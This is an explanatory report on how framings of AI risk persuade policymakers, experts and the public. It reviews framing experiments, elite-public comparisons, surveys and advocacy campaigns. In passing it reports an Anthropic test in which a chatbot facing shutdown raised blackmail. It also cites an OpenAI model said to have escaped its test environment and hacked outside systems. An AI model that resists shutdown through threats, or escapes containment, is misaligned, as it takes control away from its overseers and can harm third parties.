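# How framings of AI risk work on policymakers and experts compared with the general public

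## What is a risk framing, and how is its effect on an audience measured?

A framing is a way of presenting an issue so that some aspects of it stand out. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) can talk about lost jobs, harm to children, a contest with China, or the extinction of humanity. They address two different audiences: the policymakers and experts who write the rules and build the systems, and the general public. A message that persuades people in a Senate office might have no effect on someone scrolling through videos, or might even put them off. Testing this requires first defining what counts as a framing, who counts as an elite, and what it means for a message to "work".

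### Wording and emphasis

Researchers use "framing" for two things, which Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls equivalency framing and emphasis framing.

An equivalency framing restates the same facts in logically equivalent words. In the standard example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would certainly die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

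An emphasis framing stresses some relevant considerations over others. For example, a speaker can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Both descriptions are fair, but they differ in content. Someone who thinks about street violence may reach a different opinion from someone who thinks about the First Amendment, without either making a mistake.

Nearly all framing of AI risk is emphasis framing. Advocates mostly argue over which facts to lead with, not over how to word the same fact (for example, as "a 5% chance of disaster" or "a 95% chance of avoiding disaster"). This limits what comparing their messages can prove. If a message about jobs has a larger effect than one about extinction, the difference may come from the wording, the facts, or the remedy each message brings to mind.

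The risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system can be written five ways. The wordings and the 5% figure are only illustrations.

| Version | Illustrative message | Audience it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability estimate | There is about a 5% chance that people permanently lose control of advanced AI this century. | Technical experts, forecasters |
| National security threat | An AI system that its operators cannot control could break into military networks, and a rival state could exploit the chaos. | Policy elites |
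| Expert warning | Leading AI scientists warn that humans could lose control of this technology. | Elites and the public |
| Threat to jobs | Companies are handing whole departments to AI systems that nobody can reliably overrule. | The public |
| Threat to children | Companies cannot fully control how their AI behaves, and your children talk to it every night. | The public |

The probability estimate and the national security version are framings for elites. Researchers and forecasters already talk in probabilities, and national security is already the job of defence and intelligence officials. The expert warning relies on the authority of technical experts, but advocates have aimed it at everybody. The jobs and children versions start from worries that ordinary people already have.

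Those last two also move away from the original risk. A parent who finds the message about children convincing may want an age limit on chatbots, which would do little about loss of control. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend everyday themes for mass campaigns but concede that public pressure could stop at shallow measures. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety.

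### Elites, experts and everyone else

Policy elites are the people who make or directly shape public decisions. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) adopts a definition of elites as people who occupy top positions, rank highest in their branch of authority, and exercise significant influence over social and political change. Members of legislatures, senior judges and ambassadors all qualify. For AI policy, it makes sense to include legislative staff and senior advisers as well, since they often read the briefing before the legislator does.

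A technical expert is someone with specialist knowledge of the risk, such as a machine-learning researcher, a climate scientist or a doctor. Technical experts and policymakers overlap less than the phrase "elite opinion" suggests. A senator can vote on AI rules without knowing how models are trained, while a researcher who knows how they fail can have no say over the law. Experts are also laypeople outside their own field, so a cardiologist hearing about rogue AI probably has more in common with the general public than with an AI researcher.

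Dietrich and colleagues warn against using members of the public as stand-ins for policymakers. They describe a study in which ordinary people, asked to act as leaders, mostly gave exaggerated versions of their own views, with hawks becoming more hawkish and doves more dovish. Researchers therefore need to recruit real elites, which they have seldom done in studies of AI. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, drew on a database of AI opinion studies from 2014 to 2023 and found that the overwhelming majority covered American adults in general, with little on groups such as policymakers. There is more evidence outside AI. For example, Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, re-examined 162 treatments that had each been given to both elites and citizens.

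### What a message can change

A message can change four things in its audience. The first is belief, meaning whether people think the risk is real, likely or serious. The second is salience, which is how important people think the issue is relative to others. The third is support for a policy, such as compulsory safety tests. The fourth is action, such as a citizen signing a petition or phoning a representative, or a legislator sponsoring a bill.

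These responses do not seem to form a steady progression from worry to political action, though campaigners sometimes talk as if they did. Many people are concerned about AI but consider other problems more important. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about loss of control over AI. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

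People's beliefs about AI risk also do not always predict their support for policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Shorter timelines made respondents slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in the first round backed six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. An advocate who wanted only those policies might not have needed to persuade participants to worry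 about catastrophe.

Action is the hardest of the four to change. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues report, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible effects on behaviour. By a common convention, "medium" means about half a standard deviation, enough to move the average person who saw a framing above roughly 69% of the comparison group. Effects were small in the more realistic experiments, where participants heard competing framings. People usually hear competing messages about AI too, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to what a campaign could expect.

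Most research on AI opinion can't help with this problem because it measures only beliefs. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 88% of survey questions covered what people know or think about AI, 4% covered emotions and 7% covered behaviour.

### Four ways to test a message

In a randomized survey experiment, chance decides who reads the message and who reads nothing, or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Since only chance separates the groups, they should be alike on average, and any difference beyond sampling noise comes from the message. The quantity of interest is the treatment effect:

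treatment effect = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it

If 60% of people who read a message support a licensing law, compared with 52% of the control group, the message raised support by 8 percentage points. This comparison is the best inexpensive way to learn whether a message changes stated beliefs or policy support. Its weakness is that participants read the text because they are paid to, usually answer within minutes, and hear no opposing arguments.

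A field experiment randomly assigns messages to people in their ordinary lives. An advocacy group could send half the offices in a state legislature a letter about national security and the other half a letter about jobs, then count replies, meetings and eventually votes. This measures real behaviour, in a setting where the letter competes with everything else in the inbox. But researchers have less control. Many recipients never open the letter, staff in neighbouring offices discuss what they received, and the result seldom shows why a message worked. The sample is also small because there are few legislators.

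Forced-choice ranking instead measures which messages people prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues used a version called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and recruited 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. On average, each respondent saw each message a little over three times. A message gets a high score if people often pick it as most compelling and seldom as least compelling.

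The method is good at separating messages that would all earn "somewhat convincing" on an ordinary rating scale, but every score is relative to the other messages in the set. Existential risk came last of the six themes in this test, yet those messages might still have persuaded people who read them alone. The test also can't show whether the winning messages would have persuaded anyone, because it had no control group and relied on respondents' judgments of what would move them to act, which people are not especially good at predicting.

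In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see how they respond to each sentence. This helps researchers revise a script, but it is weak evidence that the script works. In the first of Engagious's two rounds, for example, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies; liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, and reported "a sizable persuasive effect". The story may well explain the effect, but Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a stronger one, that AI is dehumanizing. Without a group that heard the old script at the same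 time, researchers can't tell how much each change contributed.

Researchers can combine these methods. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) drew on interviews, a pilot survey, group discussions and experimental surveys. That order seems sensible, since researchers can find candidate wordings in conversation and then test them in an experiment.

### What counts as a backfire

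Advocates say that a message "backfired" in at least three situations, and they call for different responses.

A true reversal happens when people who get a message end up further from the intended view or action than people who get no message. Only a comparison with a control group can show this, and "backfire" should normally mean this kind of reversal.

Often the message has simply produced no detectable change. A null result like this does not show that the message did harm, and it may not show that the message did nothing, because large effects can go undetected in small samples. If opinion on a yes-or-no question splits about evenly, the margin of error on the treatment effect is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 people in each group, but about 20 with 50 legislators in each group. A framing could win over or repel one legislator in ten, and the smaller study would probably miss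 it. Null results from elite samples are therefore less reliable than null results from the public.

A message can also gain on one outcome and lose on another. Presenting AI as a race with China might make people take the technology more seriously but also make them reluctant to restrain American companies. Engagious heard something similar from some conservative men, who worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China, although most of them favoured a binding international agreement. Whether such a trade-off counts as failure depends on which outcome the advocate cares about.

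Claims about AI messages often confuse being less persuasive than other messages with backfiring. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that building a popular movement around catastrophic risk would probably be difficult, "or even counterproductive". Their ranking supports "difficult" but provides no evidence for "counterproductive", since a message can rank last among 18 and still be more persuasive than no message.

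### From elite institutions to online creators

For years the people most worried about AI catastrophe seldom spoke to the public, so they had little need to know how it would respond to their message. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped create a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

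In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Prominent AI scientists signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it apparently the most successful expert warning at capturing public and media attention, but they see little strong evidence that such warnings raised public interest in regulating AI. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. They acknowledge that search data are a crude measure of salience. The data also would not show any effect that the statement had inside governments.

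By 2026 advocates were paying to reach the public directly. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society.

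Reaching the new audience required different language. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the fellows that terms like "recursive self-improvement" and "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to most people, and that "I think we might all die" starts a conversation. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, described a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The view count doesn't measure what viewers believed afterwards.

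## Do elites and the public respond differently to the same message?

Advocates who rewrote their warnings for YouTube were betting that the public needs a different message from the one that worked in government offices. They may be right, but their experience can't show it, because they changed the message and the audience at the same time. In a paired experiment, only the audience changes. Researchers run the same randomized experiment on an elite sample and a public sample, work out the treatment effect in each, and subtract one from the other:

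gap in effects = (elite treated − elite control) − (public treated − public control)

Suppose a campaign shows a short text about loss of control over AI to half of a sample of legislative staff and half of a sample of citizens, then asks everyone whether they support compulsory safety tests. In each sample, subtracting support among those who didn't see the text from support among those who did removes the effect of what that audience already thought.

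| Audience | Support without the text | Support with the text | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative staff | 70% | 76% | +6 points |
| Public | 40% | 46% | +6 points |

The text moves staff from 70% to 76% and the public from 40% to 46%, so its effect is 6 points in both groups, although staff are 30 points higher before and after. Someone who saw only the final figures might wrongly conclude that the text had worked on staff and failed with the public. A survey taken beforehand can also mislead, because two audiences might both start at 50% and the same text might raise one to 60% and leave the other unchanged.

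### What paired experiments have found

*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, is the main collection of paired experiments. It covers 162 treatments from 26 studies, in which the elites included current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers.

Elites and the public differed significantly in their response to 39 of the 162 treatments, or 24%. Some of those differences were probably due to chance, since about eight of 162 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the two groups responded identically to everything. Kertzer applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which left 19 differences, or about 12%. For the other 88% of treatments, Kertzer could not distinguish the elite response from the public one.

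Kertzer also compared the two groups' existing views, using American foreign policy surveys from 1975 to 2018 that covered 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public. The correlation between leaders' and citizens' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences between the groups, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the apparent gap in attitudes therefore reflects elites' demographics rather than their positions of power.

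A high correlation means that questions that get more support from one group also get more from the other. It would be just as high if elites were 15 points more favourable on every question, so it doesn't show that the two groups agree. Guntermann and Lenz, who re-examined Kertzer's data, found a similar pattern beyond foreign policy. They compared elites and citizens in the control groups of the paired experiments and found a correlation of 0.87 without any demographic adjustment.

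### How large a gap could these experiments detect?

Kertzer's 88% has the usual weakness of null results from elites, which is that many of the samples were small.

Take an experiment with 100 elites and 2,000 citizens, each split evenly between a treated group and a control group, and a yes-or-no question on which opinion is close to 50%. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, works out as follows:

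elite effect: √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.100, or 10 points

public effect: √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) = 0.022, or about 2 points

gap in effects: √(0.100² + 0.022²) = 0.102, or about 10 points

Nearly all the uncertainty about the gap between the message's effects on elites and on the public comes from the elite sample. For this experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the true gap would have to be about 29 points, or 2.8 standard errors. For example, a message would have to raise support by 5 points among the public and 34 points among elites. Few political messages have effects that differ this much. If the true gap were 10 points, which would matter a lot to a campaign, the experiment would detect it only about one time in six.

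Recruiting more citizens hardly helps, since the standard error would still be 10 points even with an unlimited number of them. With 2,000 citizens, researchers would need roughly 1,300 elites, more than twice the membership of the US Congress, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap.

Kertzer's 88% figure is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds. It is evidence against the idea that elites and the public routinely respond very differently, because gaps of 30 or 40 points would have shown up often, but many gaps of 5 or 10 points could have been missed.

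### Did the treatments move anybody?

Guntermann and Lenz raised a different worry about the same data. They first removed 23 treatments that they thought did not belong in the comparison. For example, one study had tested whether newspaper opinion pieces changed readers' minds, but 12 of its 16 estimates concerned issues the pieces did not discuss. Nobody expected an effect on those issues in either group, so finding no difference between elites and the public was uninformative. They then combined similar treatments within the same study, which made each estimate more precise and left 90 estimates.

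After correction, 21 of those 90 (23%) differed significantly between elites and the public, about double Kertzer's share. The combining seems to account for the increase, since the share was still 12% after the exclusions alone. This is what one would expect if the samples had been too small to detect some real gaps.

More strikingly, the public responded significantly in only 28 cases and elites in only 30. Two audiences that both ignore a message will look identical, but this doesn't show how they would respond to a message they took in. Guntermann and Lenz point out that people taking surveys often pay little attention and that political science experiments have low statistical power. They cite an estimate that the average study has an 11% chance of detecting a real effect. Few researchers had checked whether participants took in the treatment.

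Elites and the public responded differently much more often when a treatment had a detectable effect on at least one group. Their responses differed in 12 of the 28 cases (43%) where the treatment had a significant effect on the public, and in 19 of the 30 (63%) where it had one on elites. When it had no significant effect on either group, their responses differed in only 7% of cases.

Looking only at messages with significant effects exaggerates how often messages work differently on elites and the public. An estimate can be large because the true effect is large or because chance pushed it up, and chance overestimates are more common among significant results than among all results. The error carries over into the estimated gap between the two audiences, because the gap is calculated from the same estimate.

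Suppose that, in the experiment with 100 elites and 2,000 citizens, the message truly moves both audiences by 5 points, so there is no gap. The elite estimate has to reach nearly 20 points to be significant. When it does, the public estimate will usually still be close to 5, so the gap looks like 15 points or more. About 40% of experiments with a significant elite effect would also show a significant gap, compared with 5% of all such experiments. Selecting cases where the public moved causes less distortion if the public sample is large, which may partly explain why the public's share is 43% and the elites' is 63%. The 7% figure is misleading in the other direction, because two estimates that are both small will rarely differ by much.

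The true rate for effective messages is probably between 12% and 63%, and Guntermann and Lenz say that 28 and 30 cases are too few for strong conclusions. Their counts also don't show whether elites were easier or harder to move than the public, or whether either group moved the wrong way.

### Persuasion in parallel

There is some reason to think that better experiments would also find mostly small gaps. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) reports, based on many randomized experiments with Americans, that people who disagree about politics update their views in the same direction, and by about the same amount, when they get the same information.

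The name comes from a graph with support for a policy on the vertical axis. The horizontal axis runs from information against the policy, through no information, to information in favour of it. Each group's line has the same slope, though the lines can start at very different heights because Republicans and Democrats may already be far apart. For example, an argument in favour of immigration slightly raises support among both people who oppose immigration and people who already favour it.

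Coppock argues against the theory of motivated reasoning, in which people twist unwelcome evidence to fit what they want to believe. In some versions of that theory, a good argument against someone's position makes them hold it more firmly. Coppock contends that the evidence for this backlash comes from weak research designs, and that better designs lead to the opposite conclusion.

If the thesis extends to elites, an argument about AI risk that shifts the views of congressional staff should also shift citizens' views in the same direction and by a similar amount, and true backfires should be rare. Advocates could then test their arguments cheaply on the public and expect the results to carry over to policymakers, who are hard to recruit.

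It is far from certain that Coppock's findings extend to legislators. Coppock compared groups within the American public, such as supporters and opponents of a policy or younger and older people. Legislators differ from all of these groups because they have staff, donors, party leaders and a voting record to worry about. Coppock also limits the thesis to persuasive information and treats group cues, which tell people where their own side stands, separately. Those cues may be one reason the groups' opinions start so far apart.

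Warnings about AI often mix information with cues. The claim that an AI model broke out of its test environment is information, while the claim that Elon Musk is worried about AI is partly information and partly a cue, because people already have opinions about Musk. Liberals and conservatives split over such warnings in Engagious's first dial tests, and the split looks more like a reaction to the messengers than to the evidence. So the parallel-lines thesis supports reusing arguments across audiences much more strongly than it supports reusing spokespeople.

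The same shift in opinion can also matter more in one group than in another. A 5-point shift might take a legislative committee from 48% support to 53%, enough to pass a bill, while taking the public from 20% to 25%. An advocate would reasonably say that the message "worked" only on the committee, even though it moved both groups equally.

A survey question can itself create an apparent gap between two groups' responses to a message. If 95% of an audience already agrees that AI is risky, a yes-or-no question can record at most a 5-point gain, even if the message makes everybody more certain. Coppock accepts that measured effects can differ between groups when the effects on their underlying attitudes are equal. This is especially likely in comparisons of elites and the public, because often only one of the two audiences has thought about the issue for years.

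### Politicians with something to gain

In more recent experiments, sitting American politicians and voters gave very different answers, but the same information shifted both groups' answers by nearly the same amount. *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram 2025) tested whether politicians are more committed to fair political competition than voters are. Participants read proposals that would weaken the minority party in a state or local government. One proposal would replace the bipartisan committee that draws voting districts with a committee appointed entirely by the governor. Only the treatment group was told which party would benefit, and it was always the participant's own.

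Bram measured support on a scale from 0 to 1. Partisan advantage moved state legislators and the public by almost the same amount, although legislators started about 10 points less supportive. Among legislators, average support was 0.34 in the control group and 0.46 in the treatment group, an effect of about 12 points. Among the public, it was 0.44 and 0.56, which Bram reports as an effect of 11 points. Local officials moved by about 17 points, roughly 6 more than the public.

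State legislators and local officials each saw two proposals suited to their level of government, while the public saw all four, so the comparison isn't exact. Only 5.4% of the state legislators whom Bram emailed responded, and only 3.7% of the local officials invited to the survey completed it. Random assignment can't show how the politicians who ignored the invitation would have reacted.

In another pair of experiments, local officials and members of the public chose between two imaginary outcomes of the 2024 elections. Bram randomly varied who won the presidency and Congress, who controlled the local governing board, what restrictions the state legislature placed on the other party's candidates, and whether the participant's pay went up or down. Officials were 57 percentage points more likely to pick an outcome if their party won both the presidency and Congress, compared with 34 points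 for the public. This 23-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since 460 officials made up to three choices each.

Some of that gap may arise because each feature's effect depends on what else people have to weigh against it. A 20% pay rise made the public 18 points more likely to choose an outcome, but officials were largely indifferent to pay, plausibly because many of them earn little from their office. With little to gain from the salary, they had more reason to choose based on party.

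Still, politicians have more at stake in elections than most citizens do, and it would be odd if this never affected how they respond. Both experiments tested how people react to learning that their side stands to win, rather than to an argument about a risk. Bram's results are therefore compatible with Coppock's thesis about information, but they suggest that a message with consequences for a politician's own party or career may affect politicians differently than it affects everyone else. An AI framing that gives a senator a popular cause to run on could be such a message.

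Bram's work also shows that initial attitudes can be poor predictors of responses. When Bram asked abstract questions about free speech, the constitution and the rights of the minority, local officials supported democratic principles more strongly than the public did. But partisan advantage swayed the officials at least as much as it swayed the public.

### What AI experts and the public already think

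Most comparisons of elites and the public on AI measure only initial attitudes. They also mostly cover technical experts, not policymakers.

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the American public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, conducted in 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was more worried about job losses, with 56% extremely or very concerned, compared with 25% of experts.

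Experts were about as concerned as the public about some risks. Seventy percent of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers. On regulation, 56% of experts and about six in ten members of the public worried more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

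O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, had found much the same combination in 2021. They compared 3,524 American adults with 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. On a five-point scale, the students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI, but their support for government regulation differed by a negligible 0.02 points. This suggests that people with AI training can be more enthusiastic about the technology than the public without needing more persuading to support regulation.

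The most relevant figures on catastrophic framing come from *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 possible developments in AI over the next decade. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated risk at 35 on average and the experts rated it at 19. For benefit, the public's average was −5 and the experts' was 15. Experts generally thought the developments were more likely to happen than the public did, but they thought it much less likely that AI would destroy humanity or that humans would lose control of it.

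Brauner and colleagues also estimated how closely people's overall view of AI tracked the risks and benefits they saw. Benefits had about three times the weight of risks among experts and about twice the weight among the public. This difference doesn't establish that warnings about risk work better on the public.

But the weights come from comparing different people at one point in time. People who see more risk in AI tend to like it less, and this tendency is stronger among the public. This comparison can't establish whether a message could make someone see more risk, or what would happen if it did. The relationship might even run the other way, with people rating AI as riskier because they already dislike it.

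The samples also differ in ways that have little to do with expertise. In the study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 81% of the students were men, compared with 49% of the public sample, and the students were younger, richer and more liberal. Only about 12% of them worked directly in AI. Gender alone can matter a great deal. In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country. As with Kertzer's foreign policy leaders, part of the apparent gap between experts and the public may reflect differences in gender or income. Pew did not weight its expert sample, so its results describe only the experts who answered.

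The main problem is that none of these surveys randomly assigned a message, and better samples would not fix that. Pew's 31-point gap in concern about jobs is consistent with at least three predictions about a warning that AI will cause mass unemployment. The warning might move the public more, because it builds on an existing worry. It might move experts more, because more of them are unconcerned and could change their minds. Or it might move both groups by the same few points, as Coppock's thesis would suggest. To test these predictions, researchers would need to show the warning to a random half of each group and include enough experts to detect a difference smaller than 29 points.

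## Which AI risk framings persuade policymakers and technical experts?

Researchers have seldom tested messages about AI on policymakers in randomized experiments, and advocates who brief politicians rarely have a comparison group. The evidence on what persuades policymakers and experts therefore comes from a few experiments, most of them on subjects other than AI, and from advocates' accounts of their own meetings.

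### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff emailed every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 people. They direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University and worked with a non-partisan AI think tank. They randomly sent each legislator one of six emails. The control email gave basic information about the think tank and linked to its website. The others offered either a story about AI or expert information with a fact sheet. Some stressed economic and geopolitical consequences, and others social and ethical ones. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar.

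Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Emails with stories raised engagement by about 30% relative to the control email. If 10 in every 100 legislators had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with a story. Emails with expert information did just as well as stories. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics among legislators of both parties.

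Schiff and Schiff avoided two common problems with elite samples. They didn't rely on legislators who volunteer for surveys, and they sent each version of the email to roughly 1,200 people, a large number for an elite experiment.

But the clicks don't show what legislators believed afterwards, so they don't measure persuasion. Someone might open a fact sheet because it worries them, because they expect to disagree with it, or because they need something for a briefing file. The two stories also suggest different policies, so legislators who all count as engaged might vote differently. One who read about China might vote to subsidize American AI companies, while one who read about Robert Williams might vote to restrict police use of AI.

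The control email also makes the 30% increase harder to interpret, because it linked to an organization's website while the other emails offered something to read about AI. Part of the increase may be because legislators would rather read about AI than about a think tank. Comparing stories with expert information avoids this problem, so the finding that the two did equally well is probably more useful to advocates than the 30%.

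The experiment suggests that a story about competition with China and one about a present-day injustice can both get a legislator's attention. Neither story was about losing control of AI or human extinction, so the experiment doesn't show how a warning about catastrophe would compare.

### A story that worked on the public but not on legislators

An experiment on childcare gives some reason to doubt that an engaging story also persuades. In *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages supporting state childcare funding on 623 state legislators in autumn 2019. One group read arguments for funding with a story about a Denver couple struggling to find affordable care for their two children. A second group read the same arguments without the story, a third read them with a shortened story, and a control group read nothing. All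 four groups then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Full story compared with no message | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the three policies in the message | −0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intention to advocate for them | −0.36 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with arguments in favour | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Agreement with arguments against | +0.42 | 0.02 |

Legislators who read the story were less inclined to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a brief. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their support for the policies did not change significantly. The story reduced agreement with the arguments in favour by 0.57 points more among Republicans than among Democrats.

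This counts as a true backfire on advocacy, but the result is fragile. The story did worse on all four outcomes, but they come from the same people, so they aren't four separate confirmations. None of the four comparisons would have remained significant if Winett and colleagues had applied a correction like Kertzer's.

The researchers also dropped participants who spent under 20 seconds on a message. The control group had no message to read, so this could have left more attentive people in the other groups, although the groups' demographics still looked similar. I think it is safer to conclude that the story didn't help than that it did harm.

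The same story that failed with legislators raised the American public's support for childcare policies, regardless of party, in a separate experiment that autumn. Winett and colleagues can only guess why legislators responded differently. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so members may have had a voting record to defend. Legislators also have to weigh budgets and deals with colleagues, and they use stories to promote their own policies, which may make them more sceptical of other people's. Support among fiscal liberals started at 6.36 out of 7, which left little room for the story to raise it.

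Novelty might explain why stories did well in one experiment and badly in the other. Few legislators had taken a position on AI in 2021, and Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on it. Childcare was already a familiar partisan dispute. A story may get legislators interested in an unfamiliar issue but do little once they have taken a side. If so, stories about AI will become less effective as the parties settle their positions. But the two experiments also measured different outcomes, and the childcare story might have done well if measured by clicks.

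### Do officials listen to experts?

Officials seem to move at least a little towards expert findings. Lee (2021), in *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?*, surveyed 690 American state and local policymakers about needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. Everyone read a short neutral description of each issue they were asked about. A randomly chosen group also read one sentence of expert findings: that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified foods are safe to eat, or that rent control does not make affordable housing more available overall.

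The sentence moved officials' policy preferences towards the experts' view by 0.08 on modified food and 0.09 on rent control on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a step on a seven-point scale. The shift on needle exchanges was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance, although officials who read the sentence raised their estimate of how many experts held that view.

Lee found no significant difference between the parties in the main analysis. But when Lee counted only whether officials sided with the experts, Republicans moved 16 points further than Democrats on rent control, where the evidence favored their side. So partisanship probably affects how officials respond to evidence, even if it doesn't stop them from listening. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reran Lee's code in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (2024) and got nearly the same results. This makes a coding error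 unlikely, but it doesn't test the findings on new officials.

The quality of the evidence also seems to matter. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which 232 elected local officials read either strong or weak evidence about policies such as cash assistance and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence, drawn from multiple studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence, drawn from anecdotes or single small studies, barely changed it.

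Evidence can also change what governments do. In *How research affects policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019) told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Reminder letters are cheap and hardly anyone objects to them, so this is close to a best case for an advocate with good evidence.

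This evidence favours using expert warnings about AI, but the officials in Lee's study read about questions on which most experts agree, and AI experts disagree about catastrophe. A legislator who hears that leading scientists fear extinction can easily find other scientists who don't. A forecast about future systems is also a different kind of evidence from a review of existing needle exchanges. Advocates may therefore get a weaker response than Lee did, particularly from officials who have already heard opposing views.

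### Extinction in the British Parliament

ControlAI has tried expert warnings on politicians more systematically than most advocacy groups. Leticia García Martínez, a policy advisor there, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, nearly all to members of the UK Parliament or the devolved legislatures, and 14 to staff alone. ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short statement, which says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement also says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

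García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the staffers and MPs who first saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it. The prediction was wrong, which gives advocates who avoid the word because they assume politicians will recoil from it a reason to reconsider.

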